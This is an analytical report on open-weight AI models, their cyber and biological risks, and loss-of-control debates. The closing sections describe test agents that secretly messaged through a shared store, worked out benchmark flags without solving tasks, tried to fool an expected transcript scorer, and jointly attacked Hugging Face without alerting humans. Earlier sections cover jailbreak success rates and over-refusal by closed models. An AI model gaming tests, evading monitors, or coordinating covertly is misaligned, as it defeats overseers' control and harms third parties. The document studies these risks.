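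DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earns a company respect and makes it attractive. In another translation, quoted in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, such a company gains "soft power". Liang was answering a question about what protects his business, and his answer was about talented staff, not foreign policy. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved towards closed models, he said that DeepSeek would not.

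Liang went into more detail at a four-hour online meeting with investors in May 2026, according to a transcript that leaked in July. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript, but two reports suggest that it is broadly accurate. *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (TMTPost, 2026) reported in May, before the leak, that he told investors he would put open-source research ahead of commerce. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks went viral.

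In the Chinese transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's vision requires open source and that he could not organise his staff without that vision. He describes keeping the team together as perhaps the company's only core interest. He also says he would gladly help competitors, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, reproduce DeepSeek's results.

Liang's other argument is about what he calls restraint. He imagines AI eventually accounting for perhaps a tenth of the world's economic output, far too much for one company to keep. He argues that a company that tries to take 5% of global GDP will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, until the share is too small to sustain a company. Publishing weights is a way of claiming less and meeting less resistance. LeCun and Mensch also object to companies that want to own AI, but they see monopoly as a political danger that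 people must prevent, while Liang sees it as a business strategy that will fail.

Liang can maintain this restraint partly because of how DeepSeek sets its prices. It charges enough for access to its models to recover the cost of a server in ten months, and over a working life of five years the server would bring in about six times its cost. Other companies can download the same weights and sell access to them, but Liang says their running costs are too high to profit at DeepSeek's prices. Openness would hurt DeepSeek only if it charged far more, because others could then undercut it.

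This works as long as DeepSeek runs its models more cheaply than anyone else. Liang told the investors that its strongest models would probably be open too, because he saw no benefit in closing them. That is a weaker promise than the one he made in 2024, since he might later see a benefit in closing them.

Liang now has outside shareholders to consider. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China, reports that the company raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and a national AI fund 1 billion.

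Liang's remarks only partly support analysts' common explanation that Chinese developers are open because they lack chips to serve users. He said that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and would buy all it could at a reasonable price, but he expected demand, not computing power, to limit its sales to businesses. He put more emphasis on the shortage of chips for training. To match the largest American models, which he thought used about 800 billion parameters at a time, he said DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest.

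### What DeepSeek's leaders and staff say about danger

Liang told the investors that on the way to AGI, he expects models to learn continuously from experience, as a new employee does, then start designing their own successors, with capable robots coming after that. DeepSeek already builds each model mainly to help its own researchers make the next one, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. Many safety researchers regard this kind of self-improvement as a likely route to loss of control. Zuckerberg also wants self-improvement, but he says it could make one system more powerful than all the others.

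Liang described no such danger. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that the possible dangers of AGI never came up in four hours of conversation. They are also missing from the company's mission statement, which is about exploring AGI with curiosity. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek acts out of great goodwill towards the world, but he did not say what it would do with a model that turned out to be dangerous. His silence doesn't show that he thinks catastrophe is impossible, or that he worries about it in private.

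One of his staff, senior DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli, was gloomier at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. According to Reuters, he said he was very positive about the technology but negative about its effect on society. He thought AI could threaten jobs within five to ten years and take over the rest of human work in the ten to twenty years ahead, and that technology companies would then need to act as society's defenders. That disruption would be severe, but Chen was not talking about mass death or machines that people cannot stop. Keeping weights closed would do little to prevent the job losses, since a closed model can replace workers just as well.

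### DeepSeek V3.2 and the missing safety tests

DeepSeek released the weights of V3.2 on 1 December 2025, and critics complained that it had not documented any safety testing. DeepSeek's own paper on the model supports their complaint. It describes a way to process long texts with less computation, more reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes) and training for agents, but it reports no safety tests.

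DeepSeek does some safety testing. Its peer-reviewed paper on R1, published about eight months after the weights, included a 12-page safety report, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found a figure in DeepSeek's papers showing that jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) worked on DeepSeek's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

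DeepSeek said that its "risk control system" had solved the problem, but that system protects only DeepSeek's own service and may not work very well even there. Researchers at China Media Project tried R1 on DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running, and within minutes obtained instructions for producing anthrax, fentanyl and several explosives. They used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI has since blocked the trick, and it closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of these prompts.

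Such tests measure how easily a model stops refusing, not how much it could help someone without laboratory skills, which matters more for catastrophic risk. An anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek tests for dangerous abilities before each release without disclosing it. If so, outsiders cannot judge the tests or use the results to decide whether to run the model.

DeepSeek's pace makes careful reporting harder. Liang told the investors that he was comfortable releasing a version every two or three months. If each safety report took as long as the one on R1, DeepSeek would have replaced the model at least twice before its report came out.

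### Moonshot cuts a model's hacking ability

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 as a hosted service and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Before the launch, it deliberately made the model worse at hacking by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping the model's general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the danger unusually frank for a product launch.

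To measure the effect of the filtering, Moonshot tested how well two versions of the model could find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The filtered version scored 81%, and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Filtering therefore reduced the improvement over Kimi K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

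The cut was probably small because finding and exploiting a flaw depends largely on understanding code, which Moonshot's customers want the model to do well. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the new model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. If the company filtered only the data for that further training, the new model still has whatever hacking knowledge K3 had.

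Leaving dangerous material out of training is still harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. To restore the missing ability, someone would have to find suitable training exercises and pay to train a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. That should deter most criminals, but not a government.

Moonshot's aim, as worded, is also easy to meet. The "absolute frontier" includes closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, so a company could publish a model almost as good at hacking as the best closed one and still keep to that aim. But Anthropic can monitor how people use Mythos and cut off their access, which nobody can do with a private copy of Kimi.

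A stricter criterion would be that a release must not let people do more unobserved than they already could. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably fails it. NIST, the American standards agency, had found Kimi K3 better at exploiting flaws than the strongest open-weight model of June 2026, and K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's test.

Moonshot argues that open models improve security because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The argument is plausible, and Mistral also makes it for Large 4. By this reasoning, Moonshot's filtering denied defenders some of that benefit. The company evidently thought this was acceptable, at least up to a point.

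As well as being cautious, Moonshot may have wanted a model that was easier to defend to officials, as one with weaker hacking skills is. A week before the launch, the Chinese government had proposed its export restrictions on AI that finds software vulnerabilities, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is well above the draft's limit of 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before the draft appeared, but it could have anticipated such rules.

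Even so, Moonshot made its product worse at something many customers would value, and published the figures. That is better evidence of concern about misuse than a speech would be. It shows concern about cyberattacks, but neither the filtering nor the stated aim indicates what Moonshot or its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, thinks about biological weapons or loss of control.

Moonshot has other reasons to publish. Its licence for Kimi K2 required companies to credit the model if their products had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than $20 million a month, so wide use brought publicity. The Kimi K2 technical report included a section on safety evaluations. Meinhardt and colleagues do not record such a section in the Qwen3 or GLM-4.5 reports of the same year.

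### Alibaba keeps its largest models

Alibaba gains from openness mainly through its cloud business. It promotes Qwen as an "AI operating system" and offers to fit the models into clients' systems. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, said in September 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and earns money from what people do on their phones. Alibaba similarly hopes to give Qwen away and earn money from computing. Singapore's national AI programme built its main language model on Qwen3, which Meinhardt and colleagues thought might bring Alibaba's cloud more customers across Southeast Asia.

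This strategy does not require Alibaba to publish everything. It has released Qwen models in many sizes, some small enough for a phone, but has offered Qwen3-Max only as a service. According to Bloomberg, Alibaba did the same in mid-November 2026 with Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A developer who outgrows a free Qwen model can move to a paid one on Alibaba's cloud. Unlike a smaller company, Alibaba has the data centres to serve such customers itself.

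The October draft on exports gave Alibaba another reason to keep Qwen4-Max closed, since a company would need no export licence to sell access to a restricted model from its own servers. Alibaba had two commercial reasons to withhold the weights, so its decision is not evidence of whether it feared misuse.

Wu has also said that Alibaba's ultimate goal is a superintelligence that can improve itself and surpass people, which he presented as an opportunity. Neither that goal nor the comparison with Android amounts to a position on catastrophic risk.

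Keeping a model's weights closed does not make it safe. The trick that China Media Project used on R1 also worked on Alibaba's closed model, Qwen3-Max, which gave even more detailed answers. Alibaba can still fix Qwen3-Max, however, because it hosts the model.

### Z.AI writes down rules for release

Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University and has both state and private investors. It had recently gone public when it co-hosted a meeting of Chinese AI leaders in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. It does not own a large cloud like Alibaba's, so it works with clients that use many different providers, and open weights suit that business because they can run on any of them.

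Z.AI has also written more about severe risk than marketing requires. Its staff worked on the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues, and it released GLM-5.3 in stages. This was a marked change from August 2025, when its GLM-4.5 technical report concentrated on benchmark performance.

By June 2026 GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at cyberattacks in NIST's assessment, so Z.AI had good reason to expect that the model's successor would be useful to attackers. Moonshot likewise began to filter its training data after Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2. Both companies took precautions against a danger that their own models had made concrete, and neither needed a theory of superintelligence to do so.

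The framework's omission of loss of control is a judgement about open weights and does not show what Tang Jie, Z.AI's founder, thinks about the chance of catastrophe. The staged release does show that the company was willing to give defenders a head start before releasing the weights to everyone.

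## Does publishing weights add to the risk of catastrophe?

Z.AI and Moonshot took precautions because their models had become good at hacking. Publishing a very capable model may still add almost no danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. The added danger depends on what the model offers attackers beyond their existing tools, so even a mediocre model may add a lot if nothing like it was available before.

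### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard version of this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected that researchers often showed an open model giving dangerous help without checking whether a search engine would have done the same. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk.

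Their method has six steps. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a convenient example because test results are available from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The two institutes published it in July 2026, a few days before the weights were due to be released.

1. Define the threat. Suppose a criminal has one foothold in a small company's network, perhaps through a stolen password, and wants to take over the rest.

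2. Estimate the risk that already exists. The criminal could do the work by hand, hire someone or use an older open model. The testers' simulated company network has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, reached step 11 on average.

3. List the existing defences. The company can patch its software and watch its network. If the criminal uses a closed model, its developer may notice and close the account.

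4. Measure what the new model adds. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Four closed models had also completed the attack, the best of them in seven of ten attempts, but the testers had switched off protections that ordinary customers face.

5. Ask how easily defenders could cope with the addition. Nobody was guarding the simulated network, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. Ordinary monitoring might therefore stop many such attacks, at companies that have it.

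6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and failed attempts cost nothing, ten attempts give the criminal a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A company that notices the first attempt may not allow a second.

On this evidence, Kimi K3 gives criminals some real extra help in attacking weakly defended networks. The tests show much less about well-defended ones, and taking over a small company's network is far less harmful than a catastrophe. An analyst worried about the power grid would have to repeat the analysis from the first step.

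The answer also depends on which models a release is compared with. Kimi K3 can do moderately more than GLM-5.2 could, but nothing that the best closed models can't do with their protections off. Its marginal risk therefore depends heavily on how often criminals get past those protections, which nobody knows. Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

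The baseline also moves, because each published model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. A series of releases could add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds only a little. Marginal risk is therefore useful for judging one release, but it can mislead people who are deciding whether to keep publishing every new generation.

### Scrutiny of weights and scrutiny of code

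Supporters of open source expect outside scrutiny to reduce these dangers, as it has in software. The comparison holds for testing, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some kinds of safety research require access to the weights.

The comparison with software fails because a model is harder to repair. A programmer who finds a flaw in software can usually trace it to particular lines and rewrite them. When a tester finds that a model can write attacks, there is no faulty part to fix, because much of that ability is the same understanding of code that customers want. By then other people have copies and can train out any safeguards the developer added. Testing before release doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that current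 tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Software's own record of catching flaws is also weaker than Raymond's "enough eyeballs" suggests, apparently because few people looked hard enough. The OpenBSD flaw lasted 27 years in code that anyone could read. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.AI reported that its model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old.

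This supports Moonshot's argument that open models help people inspect neglected software. The flaws a model finds in code are ordinary ones that a programmer can fix, so an open model could provide the review that many projects never had, though it could also help attackers find flaws to exploit.

### How far open models trail

AISI has measured how long open models take to match the hacking skills of closed ones. In July 2026 it put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

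The estimate rests on two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems a data analyst might solve to ones for a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. The second kind of test uses simulated networks, where a model has to keep a long attack going. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this second comparison weaker because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

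Open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run through a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. A run with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did not get as far. A low price matters to an attacker who expects most attempts to fail.

AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be a little smaller. It also warns against applying the result to other subjects, so open models could be either further behind or closer in biology.

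AISI treats the gap as preparation time. When a closed model shows a new ability, defenders have about that long to fix the weaknesses it could be used to exploit before people can use the same ability in an open model without supervision. The danger can rise even if the gap stays constant, because a sudden improvement in closed models will probably appear in open ones a few months later.

That seems to be what happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. In May, Mensch told the French inquiry that this ability had been rising linearly and predictably, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's results. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would reproduce the jump.

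### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Z.AI had published the weights of GLM-5.3 about four and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

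Vonk (2026) gives the main scores in *Open weights, no brakes*. In one test, each model tried to turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 harder tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had scored zero. In July, Kimi K3 had also failed to produce a complete attack for any of the 41 V8 flaws in the British and American test.

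The V8 flaws were already public, so the test did not measure whether a model could discover them. It is still relevant to defence because an attacker can study a published patch to learn what was wrong, then attack people who have not installed it. A model that quickly turns known flaws into attacks gives those people less time to install the patch.

Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find undiscovered flaws. A researcher gave it a popular browser to work on for a day and spent less than an hour supervising. According to Vonk, the model found several and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

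The most disputed part of the report concerns safeguards. Fasano and colleagues say that Z.AI released the model without meaningful safeguards, and that simple techniques bypassed the existing ones in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's protected Claude models. Baptista and Chen report that Z.AI said it had added several layers of protection, including systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Both descriptions can be accurate, because screening and monitoring work only where Z.AI runs the model.

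Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it benefits if governments and customers come to distrust open ones. It also chose the tests on which its own protections did so well. But others with less to gain have confirmed its main finding about the model's abilities. On 17 September, before Anthropic published, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, a security firm, which was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code.

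Most of Anthropic's opponents dispute what should follow from the tests, not the scores themselves. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, contrasts Amodei's caution with the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Huang also has a commercial interest, since people who run their own models need chips. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that an American ban would leave other countries using Chinese open models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly says in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere.

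This is a marginal-risk argument, and it works for a model that is no better than those already available. It would not have justified publishing GLM-5.3 itself, because no model that people could download in August was as good.

### Attackers and defenders with the same model

Fasano and colleagues concede that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too. Z.AI argued for publishing it on the grounds that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have such tools, and that a few makers of closed models should not control them. The 2,436 flaws lend this argument some support, although finding a flaw makes people safer only if it is fixed.

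Other defenders had found open models useful even earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier work.

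Hugging Face had a more urgent need in July, when American models refused to do some of the work of responding to a break-in and the company turned to a Chinese open model. Zuckerberg has cited the case as an example of patching flaws, but Hall describes the work as investigating the attack. The case still shows that a closed model's refusals can hurt the victim of an attack. Keeping weights private had not prevented this attack, which came from a closed developer's agents.

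It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 80 of them at random. The attackers will have about 16 flaws that the defenders missed (100 × 0.8 × 0.2), and they may need only one. Defenders would have to find 99 to leave the attackers with fewer than one on average. If both sides run the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. But defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and a hospital that installs updates twice a year stays exposed for months after a patch is available.

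How long defenders have before attackers get a similar model matters more than how many flaws they find. Mythos Preview's restricted release let defenders find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Z.AI gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to find many flaws but hardly enough to repair the affected machines. Zhang adds that AI tools are still too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems attackers most want to reach, and cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

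Some evidence now comes from real attacks. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

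The rise began soon after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 may not have caused it. Attackers also use closed models through resold access. Without open models, some of them would presumably buy more stolen accounts, though they would pay more and risk losing the accounts. Open weights probably make such attacks more common, but nothing the agency described comes close to the collapse of vital systems.

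### Biology

The defender's advantages mostly disappear in biology. A company can repair a program in days and send the fix to every user who will accept it, but scientists took nearly a year to develop Covid vaccines, even at record speed. Access to a model that can answer questions about viruses does not make people immune to them. However, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and may need months of work that somebody could notice.

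Models have much of the information. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems that come up in the laboratory. The dispute is about how much this helps someone who has to do the work.

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed that someone would alter the model after release, so they trained their own versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared these versions with o3, OpenAI's closed model released that April, and with other open-weight models.

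The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below the level at which it thinks a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. Zhang reports that on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

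These results supported the release, since people could already download models that were almost as good. OpenAI was also right to test a version deliberately made more dangerous, because that came closer to what a determined user would do. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and it tested what the model knew but not whether anyone could use that knowledge in a laboratory. By that summer, several open models had come close to OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on this test, so releasing one more made little difference.

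*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the missing test with people. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They measured how well the novices completed tasks that together stand in for the work of building a virus.

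Of those with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without it. The difference was not significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that fell just short of significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

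This trial is the best direct evidence that LeCun's 2024 claim about bioweapons held for the models of mid-2025, at least for novices. It doesn't prove that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By the standard formula, each group would have needed about 320 people, roughly four times as many as it had, to reliably detect a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

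The models are also more than a year old. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If open models are only months behind in biology as well, people may now be able to download one about as capable. Nobody has published a test of whether they can. A trained biologist might also gain more than a novice, because someone who can already handle cells may lack only the answer to a particular question.

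### Which claims hold up

The best-supported claim for open-source models is that they allow outside scrutiny. Independent testers quickly examined Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 and published results that the models' developers had not. Open models also help defenders inspect software and investigate attacks, sometimes when closed models refuse to help.

The cyber tests count against LeCun's comparison with the printing press, since a library does not find unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack. Zuckerberg's confidence in well-equipped defenders may be justified for large organisations with good security, but it is less reassuring for a small water company.

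So far, open weights have probably increased the number of cyberattacks, but no public evidence shows that they have caused a catastrophe. The marginal risk in biology could be close to zero or quite large, and the 2025 studies cannot show which is true of current models.

Better records of real incidents would do the most to resolve the disagreement over cyberattacks. Investigators would need to establish which model an attacker used, what the attacker could do without it and whether a patch was available. If attackers with open models repeatedly brought down essential services that similar attackers without them had failed to damage, it would be hard to argue that publishing weights adds little risk. The case for openness would be much stronger if attackers mainly hit companies that had ignored old patches, and defenders with the same models were fixing flaws faster than attackers could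 use them.

In biology, nobody should wait for incidents when researchers could repeat the novice trial with a current open-weight model with its refusals disabled, and compare it with an ordinary closed model and the internet alone. With at least 320 people in each group, they could detect a doubling in the number who finish. A clear gain for the open-model group would be a strong reason not to publish that model or anything more capable. If the groups performed about equally, publication would look much safer for novice use, but researchers would still have to run a separate trial with trained biologists and repeat both trials as models improved.

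## Is concentrated power or loss of control the greater danger?

Cyberattacks and biological weapons need an attacker, but people could lose control of AI, or a few people could come to control everyone else through it, without anyone planning it. Supporters of openness mostly agree that concentrated power is dangerous, but they disagree about loss of control. LeCun thinks today's models are too limited to take over, and Mensch says people can always unplug them. Zuckerberg accepts that the danger is real and proposes distributing AI widely as the remedy. Xi wants governments to prevent it with laws and monitoring.

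LeCun's confidence is not typical of his field. Bengio (2024), in *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine learning papers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. These estimates are guesses, but so many researchers share the worry that it is hard to dismiss as a rival company's marketing.

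### Bengio's three dangers

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, declines to choose between the two dangers. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) lists three: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He argues that the world has to manage them together because a remedy for one can worsen another. Publishing every model would give weak actors the means to cause harm, while keeping every model inside one laboratory would give its owners more power. He writes elsewhere that even if scientists learned to control a superintelligence, the world would still lack institutions to stop its owners from abusing it.

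In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that his research group relies on open-weight models and that they help to share power, "in a way". Some people with no models to release also fear concentrated power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) examines an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He thinks fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed this risk.

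In Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument, loss of control is a form of concentrated power in which an AI system holds the power, so distributing AI widely would solve both problems. This would work only if agents serving different people act as rivals and the well-behaved ones can stop the others. Access to a model must also give people real power, and no single system can become far more capable than the rest.

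### Rivals or accomplices

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far on how large numbers of agents treat one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

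OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. Some found they could leave messages there by writing them as the names of new folders. An agent with an impossible task asked for help this way. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

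Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and submitting it would have earned a pass. But they had inferred from the paper describing the test that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such check. Because they expected one, hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about the scorer.

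The agents cooperated well. They divided the work, assigned owners to shared tools and, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, began signing messages cryptographically. Some ran experiments that were almost certain to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others.

One agent refused to join the attack, which it described in its reasoning as malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset from a compromised machine, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. But as the attack grew, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

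This counts against the idea that having many agents is enough to keep them honest. It is a weaker test of Zuckerberg's proposal, which relies on agents with different owners and on laboratories whose models have different values. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. No attacker had a user whose interests conflicted with those of another attacker's user. One OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of what they did.

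Still, these agents had many different tasks, and a shared obstacle brought them together. Personal agents would also share obstacles, such as the security checks that limit what they may do, and would have many ways to reach one another. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), imagines the same events with email, Slack and WhatsApp in place of the software store and "personal agents like Muse" in place of OpenAI's test runs. He concludes that these are "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs" (a worm is a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine).

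Zuckerberg could fairly reply that the break-in also shows the value of having models from different developers. Hugging Face needed a Chinese open model to respond to it. The three people who investigated had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A model from another company might have been more reliable. This is a good argument for using a variety of models as overseers, which is a much more modest claim than that billions of agents will police each other.

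### Off switches and sandboxes

Much of what the same report found supports LeCun, who blames such incidents on badly designed sandboxes. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks by mistake and connected them through a store that was never designed to keep its users apart. The findings give less support to Mensch's answer, which is to unplug the system, because OpenAI did something close to that. After heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage on 4 July, it paused a number of tests, and on 6 July it replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had left there. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July a new set of agents had built the message board that led to the attack.

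An off switch also depends on someone noticing in time. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

People disagree about how alarming this is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Those copies could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more of its work. One reader replied that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were just trying very hard to complete a task.

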